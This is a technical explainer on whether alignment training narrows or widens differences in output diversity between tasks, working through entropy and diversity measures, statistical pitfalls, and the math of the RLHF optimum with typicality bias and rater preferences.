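# Does alignment training even out differences between tasks or amplify them? The equalizer and amplifier accounts

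## The two accounts and how to tell them apart

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), given the text so far. Sampling one token at a time from those probabilities produces an answer, and sampling again usually produces a different one. Developers first train a base model only to predict text. They then turn it into an assistant through a series of further stages called alignment training. The result is a tuned model, which many papers call an "aligned" or "instruct" model.

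Tuned models usually vary less than the base models they come from. If each is asked for a short story sixteen times, the tuned model's stories will tend to resemble each other more than the base model's. But the reduction may differ between tasks. A base model may vary little when it names a capital city and a great deal when it writes fiction. Alignment training could bring both tasks closer to the same low level of variety. It could also remove all variety from the capital city answers while leaving the fiction fairly varied, which would widen the difference between the tasks.

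On the equalizer account, alignment training shrinks the differences between tasks, while on the amplifier account it enlarges differences that the base model already had. Which account is right matters to anyone who samples a model repeatedly, whether to collect story ideas or to pick the best of many attempts at a proof, because it bears on which tasks still get varied outputs after training.

### From base model to assistant

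A base model continues text, so when given an instruction, it may keep writing as if the instruction were the start of a document. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers, illustrates this with a small Ministral base model.

The usual first step away from this behaviour is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers continue training the model on instructions paired with example answers. According to the guide, SFT teaches the model to recognize a task's format, keep an appropriate tone and produce structured output. Nathan Lambert's RLHF Book similarly describes SFT as teaching formatting and laying the base for following instructions.

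Preference tuning comes next, and it uses judgments of which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a separate network, the reward model, to predict those judgments, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score well. Pan, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity*, write the objective as a quantity to maximize:

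expected reward − β × KL(tuned model ‖ reference model)

The reference model is the fine-tuned model from the previous stage. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and β sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from the reference. Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from the same objective but does not use a reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both probabilities relative to the reference model.

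Many recent pipelines add a stage of reinforcement learning that rewards the model for correct outputs. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) treats SFT, DPO and this stage as the three common stages, but acknowledges that real pipelines can be much more complex.

Most comparisons of a base model with its tuned version cannot separate the effects of the training stages. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, point out that most releases include no intermediate checkpoints and that developers often interleave and repeat the stages. These comparisons therefore usually measure the combined effect of all the stages, along with any difference in prompts. Yang and colleagues, for example, give the tuned models their official chat templates, the fixed markup that surrounds a user's message, so the two conditions differ in markup as well as training.

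### Measures of variety

Entropy is a measure of how spread out a model's probabilities are over the possible outputs. For outputs with probabilities p it is

H = −Σ p ln p

and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. One certain output gives an entropy of 0. Two equally likely outputs give 0.69 nats, and ten equally likely outputs give 2.30.

A whole answer is a long sequence of tokens, so its total entropy grows with its length. Yang and colleagues divide the length out and then undo the logarithm, which gives the branching factor:

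B(x) = exp( H(Y₁, …, Y_N | x) / N )

Here x is the prompt, N is the number of tokens, and H(Y₁, …, Y_N | x) is the entropy of the whole output given that prompt. The output can be pictured as a path through a tree, where each token is a choice of branch. A branching factor of 1 means that the model never had a choice to make, while 3 means that it was, on average, as uncertain as if it had three equally likely tokens to choose from at every step. Yang and colleagues find that tuned models typically have branching factors two to five times lower than those of their base models.

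Nobody can sum over every possible text, so they estimate the quantity from 50 sampled answers per prompt. For short answers, they compute the entropy at each step and average it. For long answers, they use the negative log-probability of the sampled text divided by its length, which takes less computation, relying on a theorem that the two measures converge as the text gets longer. A task's branching factor is the mean over its prompts.

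Dividing total entropy by length makes the branching factor depend on how long the answer is. For example, a 100-token answer at 0.5 nats per token and a 200-token answer at 0.25 nats per token both have a total entropy of 50 nats, but the longer one has a lower branching factor. Answer length differs between tasks, and alignment training often changes it, so some of the apparent difference in variety between tasks may be a difference in length.

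Output diversity is a different kind of quantity. It needs no access to probabilities: one samples several answers to the same prompt and asks how much they differ. "Differ" can mean several things, and Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, use four measures on sixteen answers per prompt:

- EAD counts distinct short word sequences, corrected for the number one would expect, and so captures variety of wording.
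- SBERT is the average distance between answers after a separate model has turned each into a vector that represents its meaning.
- NLI uses a classifier that judges whether one answer implies or contradicts another.
- The Vendi score converts the same meaning vectors into an effective number of dissimilar answers, from 1 (all identical) up to the number of samples.

These measures can move in opposite directions. On WritingPrompts, a story-writing task, Karouzos and colleagues find that in one line of models, EAD rises from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 after tuning, while SBERT falls from 0.54 to 0.20. The tuned stories vary more in wording but much less in content. A conclusion about equalizing based on one measure could easily fail on the other.

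Entropy also does not correspond to diversity at a fixed rate. *Preference Alignment Improves Information Conveyance in Language Models* reports that, after controls for model family, task, prompt and length, alignment nearly triples the strength of the relationship between entropy per token and diversity of meaning. If so, a nat of entropy does not represent the same thing in a tuned model as in a base model, and a comparison of tasks by entropy may not hold for diversity of meaning. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) measures functional diversity, the number of answers that differ in the way that matters for the task. This number held steady or sometimes rose during preference tuning, in contrast to earlier results on token entropy. However, the starting model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already gone through alignment training, so the experiment does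 not show what happens when a base model is aligned.

Finally, none of the plain measures accounts for quality. Pan and colleagues illustrate this with two hypothetical models of equal entropy, one that spreads its probability over good answers only and one that puts some of it on bad answers. A base model's high entropy on a task may come from errors and irrelevant text, in which case a fall in entropy would be an improvement. For tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues address this by computing diversity both over all answers and over only the correct ones. Without such a check, differences between tasks could shrink, as the equalizer account predicts, merely because training removed more errors and irrelevant text from some tasks than from others.

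### The accounts as claims about a set of tasks

Both accounts are testable given a fixed set of tasks and a measure. If x is a task's value on that measure in the base model and y is its value in the tuned model, the y values are closer together than the x values on the equalizer account and further apart on the amplifier account. The amplifier account also requires that tasks above the average in the base model be further above it after tuning.

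Variety could fall or rise overall under either account. Two outcomes would fit neither. Tuning might reduce variety by the same amount on every task, leaving the gaps between tasks unchanged, or it might reorder the tasks so thoroughly that new differences of similar size replace the old ones.

The labels "equalizer" and "amplifier" are shorthand for these two readings of the evidence. No published source seems to use them as a pair, and neither is the name of an established theory. Researchers often write that alignment "amplifies" something, but usually not a difference between tasks. For example, *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) reports that alignment amplifies a direction in a model's internal activations three- to fivefold. This direction corresponds to a tendency to follow misleading cues in the prompt. One of the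 base models, from the Qwen family, is an exception.

A denial of amplification can also be about a different quantity. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) compares four base models with their tuned versions on a score of stylistic divergence and concludes that alignment training does not make the divergence worse, because none of the four changes is statistically significant. The evidence for this conclusion is weak. The average score rises from 6.85 to 33.27, and in one pair it rises nearly thirteenfold with a p-value of 0.26, which suggests low statistical power more than the absence of an effect. The score also measures style, and the comparison does not test whether tasks move closer together or further apart.

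Neither account explains why a task starts out high or low. Task complexity is one possible explanation, but studies define it differently. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) uses the length of the shortest program that solves the task, while *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) uses the length of a model's reasoning as a proxy.

### Spread, rank and slope

The most direct test is the spread ratio, which is the standard deviation of y across tasks divided by the standard deviation of x. A ratio below 1 indicates equalizing, and a ratio above 1 indicates amplifying.

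The spread ratio doesn't show which tasks moved where. The rank correlation does, by measuring how well the order of the tasks by x agrees with their order by y. The amplifier account predicts a spread ratio above 1 and a high rank correlation. The same ratio with a rank correlation near zero would mean that tuning had created new differences rather than amplified existing ones. The rank correlation also helps distinguish a mild version of the equalizer account from a strong one. If gaps shrink but the order survives, the tuned model still reflects the base model's differences between tasks. If every task ends up at nearly the same level, any remaining order is mostly noise.

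A third statistic combines the two kinds of information. Plot y against x, one point per task, and fit a straight line by least squares. The slope is the covariance of x and y divided by the variance of x, which works out as

slope = correlation × spread ratio

where the correlation is the ordinary (Pearson) one. Since a correlation cannot exceed 1, a slope above 1 guarantees a spread ratio above 1 and a positive correlation as well. Apart from errors of measurement, then, a slope above 1 is sufficient evidence for the amplifier account on the chosen measure.

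A slope below 1 is much harder to interpret. If the spread grows by 60 percent and the correlation is 0.5, the slope is 0.8, which looks like equalizing even though the tasks have moved apart. If the spread does not change and the correlation is 0.7, the slope is 0.7, but the tasks have only changed their relative positions. So a slope below 1 supports the equalizer account only when the spread ratio is also below 1.

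The same mistake is harder to spot in a plot of the change, y − x, against the base value x. If the plot shows that the tasks with the most variety lost the most, that is not by itself evidence that tasks became more alike. The slope of this line is the slope above minus 1, so it is negative whenever the original slope is below 1, as it is in both of the examples just given.

All three statistics need a fair number of tasks, and few studies include enough. Yang and colleagues use five in their main experiments: a multiple-choice exam, controlled generation, news writing, story writing, and a synthetic task whose prompts are random characters. A standard deviation over five numbers depends heavily on each one, and the random-character task is very different from the other four. Karouzos and colleagues use fifteen tasks, but several are closely related (three are summarization, and two come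 from the same mathematics benchmark), so they provide less information than fifteen independent tasks would. Recomputing the ratio with each task left out in turn is an easy way to check how much the result depends on any single task.

### Why the verdict can depend on the scale

Suppose one task has an entropy of 2.0 nats in the base model and another has 0.5, and tuning lowers these to 0.8 and 0.2. Whether the tasks have become more alike depends on whether we compare them by difference, which falls from 1.5 to 0.6 nats, or by ratio, which stays at 4 to 1.

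The entropy gap between the two tasks has fallen from 1.5 nats to 0.6, a spread ratio of 0.4, so by this measure training has evened out the difference. But each task has lost exactly 60 percent of its entropy, and the more varied one still has four times as much as the other, so the relative difference in entropy is unchanged. The branching factors have fallen from 7.39 and 1.65 to 2.23 and 1.22, so their ratio has dropped from 4.48 to 1.82, which also counts as evening out.

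The table sets this case beside four other possible outcomes of tuning, all starting from the same two base values.

| Entropies of the two tasks (nats) | Gap in entropy | Ratio of entropies | Ratio of branching factors | Gap in branching factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: 2.0 and 0.5 | 1.5 | 4 | 4.48 | 5.74 |
| Tuned: 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.6 | 4 | 1.82 | 1.00 |
| Tuned: 0.8 and 0.1 | 0.7 | 8 | 2.01 | 1.12 |
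| Tuned: 0.4 and 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.33 | 1.11 | 0.14 |
| Tuned: 1.9 and 0.1 | 1.8 | 19 | 6.05 | 5.58 |
| Tuned: 2.0 and 0.1 | 1.9 | 20 | 6.69 | 6.28 |

With tuned values of 0.8 and 0.1, the gap in entropy shrinks by more than half but the ratio of entropies doubles, so the scales contradict each other. Supporters of either the equalizer or the amplifier account could cite this result without making an arithmetical mistake.

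Some outcomes give the same result in every column. Tuned values of 0.4 and 0.3 are always equalizing, and 2.0 and 0.1 are always amplifying. Tuned values of 1.9 and 0.1 are amplifying in the three columns that people are most likely to compute, but the plain difference in branching factors falls from 5.74 to 5.58, because the upper task's value has dropped slightly and exponentials exaggerate changes at the top of the range.

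The ratio of two branching factors gives the same information as the difference in entropy, because dividing exponentials subtracts their exponents. That leaves differences in entropy, ratios of entropy, and differences in branching factor, and the right choice depends on the question. Branching factors measure how many real options a user gets at each step, while ratios of entropy show whether training removes the same share of variety from every task.

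On the plain entropy scale, however, an amplifying result is stronger evidence than an equalizing one, because it runs against the general fall in entropy. Alignment training lowers entropy overall, and if entropy falls by the same percentage on every task, the gaps between tasks shrink by that percentage too. A spread ratio below 1, in nats, is therefore roughly what one should expect even if training treats all tasks alike, so it is weak evidence of a special equalizing tendency. A better test compares the spread ratio with the ratio of the means. In the first tuned case, mean entropy falls from 1.25 to 0.5, a ratio of 0.4, and the spread ratio is also 0.4, so the tasks have kept their relative positions. Only a spread that shrinks faster than the mean would show tasks converging beyond the general decline.

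Ratios are also unreliable near zero. If one task has a tuned entropy of 0.02 nats and another 0.01, the ratio is 2, but the difference may be only sampling error. A few such tasks can look like strong amplification on a logarithmic scale.

A task's branching factor also depends on whether we average the entropies of its prompts or their branching factors. Suppose half the prompts have an entropy of 0 and the other half an entropy of 2 nats per token. The mean entropy is 1 nat, which corresponds to a branching factor of 2.72. Yang and colleagues instead average the prompts' branching factors, 1 and 7.39, which gives 4.19. Their method therefore gives a task with uneven prompts a higher value than a task with uniform prompts and the same mean entropy, so the choice of method could change which of two tasks ranks higher.

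### Noise

Every x and y is estimated from a limited number of samples, and errors in x are a particular problem. Suppose the true values in the base model have a standard deviation of 0.5 nats across tasks, and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.25 nats. Suppose also that tuning lowers the value for every task by the same amount, so the true slope and the true spread ratio are both 1.

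The errors add to the variance of x, which rises from 0.25 to 0.3125. They add nothing to the covariance of x and y, because an accident in sampling the base model has no counterpart in the tuned model. The fitted slope is therefore

0.25 / 0.3125 = 0.8

and a reader would see mild equalizing where there is none. In general the observed slope equals the true slope times the share of the variance in x that is real. The mechanism is ordinary regression to the mean. A task that comes out very high in the base measurement is probably high partly by luck, and the luck does not repeat itself when someone measures the tuned model.

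Errors in y, by contrast, do not bias the slope, because they lower the correlation and raise the spread ratio by amounts that cancel. But the inflated spread ratio can look like amplification. If both sets of measurements are equally noisy, a true spread ratio of 1 stays at 1. The noise is probably unequal in most cases, because a model that spreads its probability widely needs more samples for a stable estimate. If only the base measurements in the example are noisy, the spread ratio comes out at 0.89, so measurement noise alone biases both tests towards the equalizer account.

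One can check for this by splitting the base model's samples into two halves and correlating the halves across tasks, which estimates how much of the variance in x is real. Dividing the slope by the corresponding share for the full sample corrects it. One can also plot the change y − x against the average of x and y instead of against x alone. The covariance between the change and the average is half the difference between the variances of y and x, so it is positive when the spread has grown and negative when it has shrunk. Equal amounts of noise in the two measurements cancel out.

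Taking more samples per prompt reduces only one source of error. The choice of prompts is another, and it acts in the opposite direction if both models answer the same prompts. An unusually open-ended batch of story prompts raises both x and y, which increases their correlation and makes the differences between tasks look more persistent than they would with fresh prompts.

### Floors and ceilings

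Entropy cannot fall below 0, and a branching factor or a Vendi score cannot fall below 1. Suppose four tasks have base entropies of 2.0, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.3 nats, and tuning lowers each by 0.6 nats or until it reaches 0. The first two tasks fall to 1.4 and 0.6, and the other two fall to 0. The standard deviation drops from 0.77 to 0.66, a spread ratio of 0.86, even though tuning applied the same pressure to every task.

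Real measurements do come close to the floor. Karouzos and colleagues report that on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, sixteen answers from a tuned model amount to about 1.3 effective answers on the Vendi score. Further training could hardly lower the score on that task, whatever it did to scores on the others.

Sampling settings can push measurements closer to the floor. Yang and colleagues use a common truncation rule that keeps only the most likely tokens, as many as it takes to reach 90 percent of the probability, and they compute entropy on what is left. At any step where a single token holds more than 90 percent, the entropy becomes exactly 0. This happens often in tuned models, so real differences in the top token's probability, say between 92 and 99.9 percent, disappear from the data. Lowering the temperature, which makes likely tokens even more likely, has a similar effect.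 In a separate experiment on science questions at a temperature of 0.6, they measure branching factors of 1.31 for the base version of Llama-3-70B and 1.28 for the tuned version. Both values are close to the floor of 1, which leaves little room for tasks to differ, and they caution against comparing these values directly with their main results.

A ceiling distorts the comparison the other way. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) draws ten answers to each of 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, and groups answers that share enough of their word pairs. Ten answers can form at most ten groups, and the base version of Qwen3-14B averages 9.26 per question. Its entropy over the groups is 2.158 nats, out of a maximum of 2.303 for ten samples. The tuned version averages 3.58 groups.

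These scores are good evidence of a large loss of variety, but they are poorly suited to comparing spreads. Scores must lie between 1 and 10, so the base model's average of 9.26 limits the standard deviation to at most 2.5, while the tuned model's average of 3.58 allows up to 4.1. The questions may differ greatly in how many distinct answers the base model could give, but a sample of ten cannot reveal this, since a question with a hundred equally likely answers and one with a thousand both score close to 10. After tuning, the scores have room to spread, which would look like amplification. Many tuned scores are also at the lower limit, with 28.5 percent of questions yielding a single group, compared with 1 percent for the base model. The two limits shift the spread ratio in opposite directions, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel.

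Drawing more answers raises the ceiling. Where that is impractical, it helps to report how many tasks are near either limit and to repeat the test without them. However, dropping those tasks also removes the most extreme cases, where the two accounts disagree most.

### Differences between tasks and differences between answers

Much of the writing on alignment and amplification is about the possible answers to a single prompt. An answer that is slightly more likely than the others in the base model becomes far more likely in the tuned model. This claim is about probabilities within one distribution, whereas the equalizer and amplifier accounts are about how distributions compare across tasks.

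The two are easy to confuse, and an invented example shows why they should be kept separate. It uses one prompt from each of two tasks, and each prompt has three possible answers. The base model gives the answers probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent for the first prompt and 70, 20 and 10 percent for the second. The tuned model gives 90, 8 and 2 percent for both. Training has amplified the most likely answer's lead within each prompt, from 1.7 to 11 times the runner-up's probability for the first and from 3.5 to 11 times for the second. It has also equalized the two prompts' entropies, which were 1.03 and 0.80 nats and are now both 0.38.

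The within-prompt findings are fairly solid. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asks models to produce answers at random according to stated probabilities. It measures the total variation distance, which is the share of probability that would have to move to turn the actual distribution into the requested one. In three model families, the tuned version misses by more than the base version, with average gaps of 0.15 for Llama, 0.26 for Mistral and 0.34 for Qwen. The base models are also unreliable and fail on both targets with five options, so the paper concludes that instruction tuning amplifies an existing tendency. *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026) finds a similar pattern. An answer that one family's base model already favours, which the paper calls a seed, predicts where probability will concentrate after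 alignment, even in a different family with an independent training pipeline.

Neither result supports the amplifier account as a claim about tasks. If every prompt has a favourite output and training pushes the probability of that output towards one, entropy approaches zero on all tasks, and they end up almost equal. Tasks with a clear favourite may get there sooner than tasks without one, so the gap between them may widen before it closes. The simplest process of this type is sharpening, in which a fixed mathematical rule shifts probability from unlikely outputs to likely ones. How far sharpening goes on each task depends on what the training rewards.

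## What the training objective predicts

The objective that RLHF maximizes has an exact solution, which gives the probability that a perfectly trained model would produce each possible answer to a prompt. For two tasks and a chosen reward, one can therefore calculate whether training reduces or increases the differences between the tasks.

### The optimum

Write x for a prompt and y for a possible answer. The reference model gives the answer a probability π_ref(y|x), the model in training gives it π(y|x), and its reward is r(x, y). In this notation, the RLHF objective for one prompt is

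Σ π(y|x) r(x, y) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the sum runs over all possible answers. A short lemma in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) splits the KL penalty in two:

−KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π) + Σ π(y|x) ln π_ref(y|x)

The first term is the entropy of the model in training, so it rewards variety. The second rewards answers that are likely under the reference model. To find the maximum, set the derivative with respect to each π(y|x) to zero, with a multiplier μ that keeps the probabilities adding up to 1:

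r(x, y) + β ln π_ref(y|x) − β ln π(y|x) − β − μ = 0

Solving for π(y|x) gives

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The objective is strictly concave, so there is no other maximum.

In words, each answer keeps its reference probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. β sets the scale. A reward advantage equal to β multiplies the odds of one answer over another by about 2.7, and an advantage of ten times β multiplies them by about 22,000. Comparing two answers removes Z(x):

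π*(y₁|x) / π*(y₂|x) = [ π_ref(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₂|x) ] · exp( (r₁ − r₂) / β )

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, draw two consequences from this ratio. At a low β, such as 0.001, even small differences in reward put nearly all the probability on one answer. If two answers have the same reward, their probability ratio stays the same as in the reference model, whatever β is. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization*, prove the same for the optimum of standard DPO.

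With a pass-or-fail reward and a small β, failing answers disappear and the passing ones keep their relative probabilities. Suppose two tasks each have four equally likely answers, an entropy of 1.39 nats. If all four pass on one task and only one passes on the other, the first task stays at 1.39 nats and the second drops to 0. Training has created a difference between tasks that started with the same entropy. Each task ends with the variety that the reference model already had among its correct answers, which can be very little. If one correct answer was a hundred times less likely than another, it remains so, which is why GX-Chen and colleagues still call the result a collapse.

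Strictly, the formula describes only the preference-tuning stage, because the reference model is the fine-tuned model. For simplicity, the examples below assume that preference tuning starts directly from the base model.

### A reward for typical text

Nothing so far sharpens the base distribution, since answers with equal rewards keep their ratios. Sharpening needs a reward that itself rises with an answer's base probability. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that human preference data contains such a reward, because raters favour familiar text. They call this typicality bias. Apart from a noise term that cancels out, their model of the reward is

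r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + a · ln π_ref(y|x)

where r_true is how useful the answer really is and a is the weight that raters give to typicality. Inside the exponential, the second term becomes a power of the base probability, and the optimum is

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1 + a/β) · exp( r_true(x, y) / β )

Any positive a makes the exponent larger than 1. If a equals β, training squares the base probabilities and then rescales them to add up to 1. The strength of sharpening depends on the ratio of a to β, so even a weak bias can have a large effect if the KL penalty is also weak.

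When answers are equally useful, the last factor is the same for all of them, so only the sharpening changes their relative probabilities. Zhang and colleagues expect this to matter most in creative writing, where many answers are about equally good and typicality determines which are favored. On an arithmetic problem, the difference in usefulness between right and wrong answers would usually outweigh typicality.

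The psychological case for the bias is that people tend to like what they have seen before and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. *Verbalized Sampling* tests for the bias with HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness scores, the answer with the higher probability under a base model tended to receive the higher helpfulness score. The estimate of a was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with an error of 0.07. An answer one standard deviation more typical than the other had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of being rated more helpful. Using all 28,283 pairs and adjusting for correctness gave somewhat lower estimates of a, 0.46 to 0.49.

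However, a badly organized answer can be correct but both unhelpful and improbable, so part of the estimate may reflect quality that the correctness score misses. The paper's second test is more exposed to this problem because it did not match answers on correctness. In that test, five base models gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one in 51.6 to 61.7 percent of pairs across four preference datasets. In one of the datasets, UltraFeedback, GPT-4 made the judgments instead of people.

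The regression that produced 0.57 used the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, so 0.57 must be converted before it goes into the formula. If raters respond to the average, the weight on the whole answer's log-probability is 0.57 divided by the number of tokens, or 0.0057 for an answer of 100 tokens. With β at 0.1, the exponent is then 1.06 for answers of 100 tokens and 1.57 for answers of 10 tokens. Without the conversion it would be 6.7, which is severe sharpening. These conversions are rough and treat all answers to a prompt as equally long. They still show that the evidence supports the direction of the effect much better than its size, and that the same bias could sharpen tasks with short answers more than tasks with long ones.

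### Weak and strong sharpening

The amount of sharpening matters a great deal for the two accounts. In an invented example with two tasks, the base model gives the two possible answers to one task probabilities of 60 and 40 percent, and the two answers to the other 90 and 10 percent. Within each task, both answers are equally useful, so training only sharpens the base model's probabilities. The table gives the calculated entropies in nats, with gaps computed before rounding. With only two tasks, the spread ratio is the entropy gap between them after training divided by the gap before training.

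| Power | Entropy, 60/40 task | Entropy, 90/10 task | Gap | Spread ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (base model) | 0.673 | 0.325 | 0.348 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.649 | 0.154 | 0.495 | 1.42 |
| 2 | 0.617 | 0.066 | 0.551 | 1.58 |
| 3 | 0.538 | 0.010 | 0.527 | 1.52 |
| 5 | 0.360 | 0.000 | 0.359 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 0.086 | 0.000 | 0.086 | 0.25 |

At power 2, the 90/10 task has lost four fifths of its entropy and the 60/40 task less than a tenth, so the gap between them widens from 0.348 to 0.551. By power 5, the 90/10 task has almost no entropy left, while the 60/40 task's entropy keeps falling. The gap is then back to about its original size, and by power 10 it has shrunk to 0.086. The same mechanism therefore amplifies the difference between tasks when it is weak and reduces it when it is strong. Two laboratories could correctly report opposite results from the same kind of training if they ran it at different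 strengths.

At power 10, however, the tasks are more equal only in absolute terms. Mean entropy has fallen to about 9 percent of its original value but the gap only to 25 percent, so the gap is now larger relative to the mean. The ratio of the two entropies grows at every step, from 2.1 in the base model to 9.4 at power 2 and more than ten million at power 10. The gap in nats narrows only because entropy cannot go below zero.

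A general rule explains the pattern. If γ is the power, the entropy of a sharpened distribution changes at the rate

dH/dγ = −γ · Var( ln π_ref )

where the variance is over answers drawn from the sharpened distribution. What a task loses depends on how unequal its answers are in log-probability. At the start the variance is 0.04 for the 60/40 task and 0.43 for the 90/10 task, so the task with less variety loses it about eleven times as fast. A task whose answers are all equally likely has a variance of zero and never loses anything.

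However, the task with lower entropy need not have the higher variance. Suppose the base model gives one answer a probability of 10 percent and spreads the other 90 percent evenly over 900 alternatives. The entropy is 6.45 nats, almost ten times that of the 60/40 task, but the variance is also much higher, at 1.91. At power 2 the entropy drops to 0.85 nats, against 0.617 for the 60/40 task, so the gap shrinks from 5.77 nats to 0.23. This time the gap shrinks much faster than the mean, and neither entropy is near zero. At power 3 the order reverses, and the task with 901 possible answers has an entropy of 0.01 nats, against 0.54 for the 60/40 task.

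Weak sharpening therefore amplifies the difference between the first pair of tasks and strong sharpening evens it out, but this pattern does not hold in general. The effect of sharpening on a task's entropy depends on the base model's entropy and on whether that entropy comes from many answers of similar probability or from a long tail of unlikely answers behind one dominant answer.

### Differences that come from the raters

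Preference tuning can also separate tasks that look the same in the base model. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, consider a prompt with two answers, y and y′, where a share p of raters prefers y. RLHF usually learns its reward through the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that

p = 1 / ( 1 + exp( −(r(y) − r(y′)) ) )

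A perfectly fitted reward model therefore gives the two answers a difference in reward of ln( p / (1 − p) ), the logarithm of the odds among raters. Inserting this into the optimum gives

π*(y) / π*(y′) = [ π_ref(y) / π_ref(y′) ] · ( p / (1 − p) )^(1/β)

Slocum and colleagues state the result as π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · p^(1/β), and show that it also holds for the optimum of DPO. They say β is usually between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the preference odds to a power between 10 and 100. In their example, 80 percent of raters prefer one answer, and at a β of 0.1 the tuned model gives that answer 99.9999 percent of the time.

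The objective also greatly amplifies smaller majorities. Suppose the reference model is evenly split and 60 percent of raters prefer y. The odds are 1.5 to 1, and 1.5 to the tenth power is about 58, so y makes up about 98 percent of the tuned model's outputs. At a β of 0.01, a 51 percent majority is enough for the same result. Slocum and colleagues give the example of two synonyms. People have almost no preference between them, but the optimal model would use one nearly every time.

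Optimizing the training objective resembles sharpening, except that it raises the raters' preferences to a high power and leaves the reference probabilities at a power of 1. Differences between tasks can therefore come entirely from the preference data. Suppose the reference model is evenly split between two answers on each of two tasks, with an entropy of 0.693 nats on each. Raters prefer one answer by 52 to 48 on the first task and by 60 to 40 on the second. With β at 0.1, the tuned entropies are 0.619 and 0.086 nats. The gap grows from zero to 0.533 nats, but the amplifier account does not describe this case because the tasks had no initial difference in entropy to amplify.

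Raters' preferences can also reverse which task has more variety. In the earlier pair of tasks, the base probabilities were 60/40 on the first and 90/10 on the second. If 60 percent of raters prefer the base model's most probable answer on the first task, raters are evenly divided on the second, and there is no typicality bias, the first task's entropy falls from 0.673 to 0.062 nats while the second's stays at 0.325. The spread ratio is 0.75, which looks like mild equalizing, although the task that had more variety now has much less than the other. These two tasks, like the earlier examples, are constructed.

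A comparison of base and tuned models cannot distinguish the effect of rater agreement from sharpening unless it also measures how much raters agreed on each task. Raters may well agree most on tasks whose answers are easy to check, and base models may also vary least on those tasks. If so, the preference data would widen differences that the base model already had, which would look like amplification by sharpening.

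Disagreement among raters is also partly noise. Slocum and colleagues cite a disagreement rate of 37 percent in HH-RLHF, the preference dataset they train on, and note that much of it is probably random error. Exaggerating the majority preference somewhat is then useful, because a majority vote is more reliable than a single vote. Noise also moves p towards 50 percent, which weakens the effect. A task with careless raters could therefore keep more variety than one with careful raters, even if people's real preferences were equally strong on both.

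### Soft Preference Learning and the role of the KL penalty

Slocum and colleagues trace the loss of diversity to β doing two jobs. It sets how strongly the tuned model stays near the reference model, and it also sets how much the objective rewards entropy. Their remedy, Soft Preference Learning, gives each job its own weight. With w as the weight on entropy and β as the weight on staying near the reference, the objective and its optimum for two answers are

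expected reward + w · H(π) + β · Σ π(y|x) ln π_ref(y|x)

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/w) · p^(1/w)

Setting w equal to β gives ordinary RLHF, while setting it to 1 makes the outputs match the raters' proportions, apart from the reference model's remaining influence. In the example with the 60 percent majority and a β of 0.1, raising w from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the majority's share from 98 percent to 88, and raising it to 1 lowers the share to 60.

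Typicality bias can be included in the same formula by adding a · ln π_ref to the reward, which changes the exponent on the reference probability to (β + a)/w. This follows from combining the two papers' formulas. Setting w to β + a would then cancel the sharpening exactly, but that would require a reliable estimate of a on the right scale.

Soft Preference Learning resembles raising the sampling temperature, but it flattens the probabilities of whole answers, which preserves their ranking, whereas ordinary temperature flattens each next-token choice separately. Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct on HH-RLHF and drew 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. For a given level of quality, Soft Preference Learning produced more diversity than DPO with a raised temperature on all nine combinations of quality and diversity measures. On the hardest GSM8K problems, with 128 attempts each,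 it beat ordinary DPO by 10 percent and DPO with a raised temperature by 4 percent. Ordinary DPO was best on easy and medium problems. Intermediate values of w worked best because quality dropped at the highest values.

Pan and colleagues later tested the method on four instruction-tuned models, with less consistent results. It produced higher average diversity than RLHF on three of them. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, however, it produced the lowest diversity of all the methods tested, at 37.2 against 38.0 for RLHF and 39.5 for the starting model, and the quality score fell from 7.67 to 6.71. Pan and colleagues attribute the instability to separating the two terms, which removes the joint constraint that a KL penalty provides.

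Other papers explain the collapse differently. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards a single answer to maximizing expected reward, and treats the KL penalty as only opposing that pressure. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* proves that the penalty prevents collapse, in the sense that every answer with a nonzero probability under the reference model keeps a nonzero probability.

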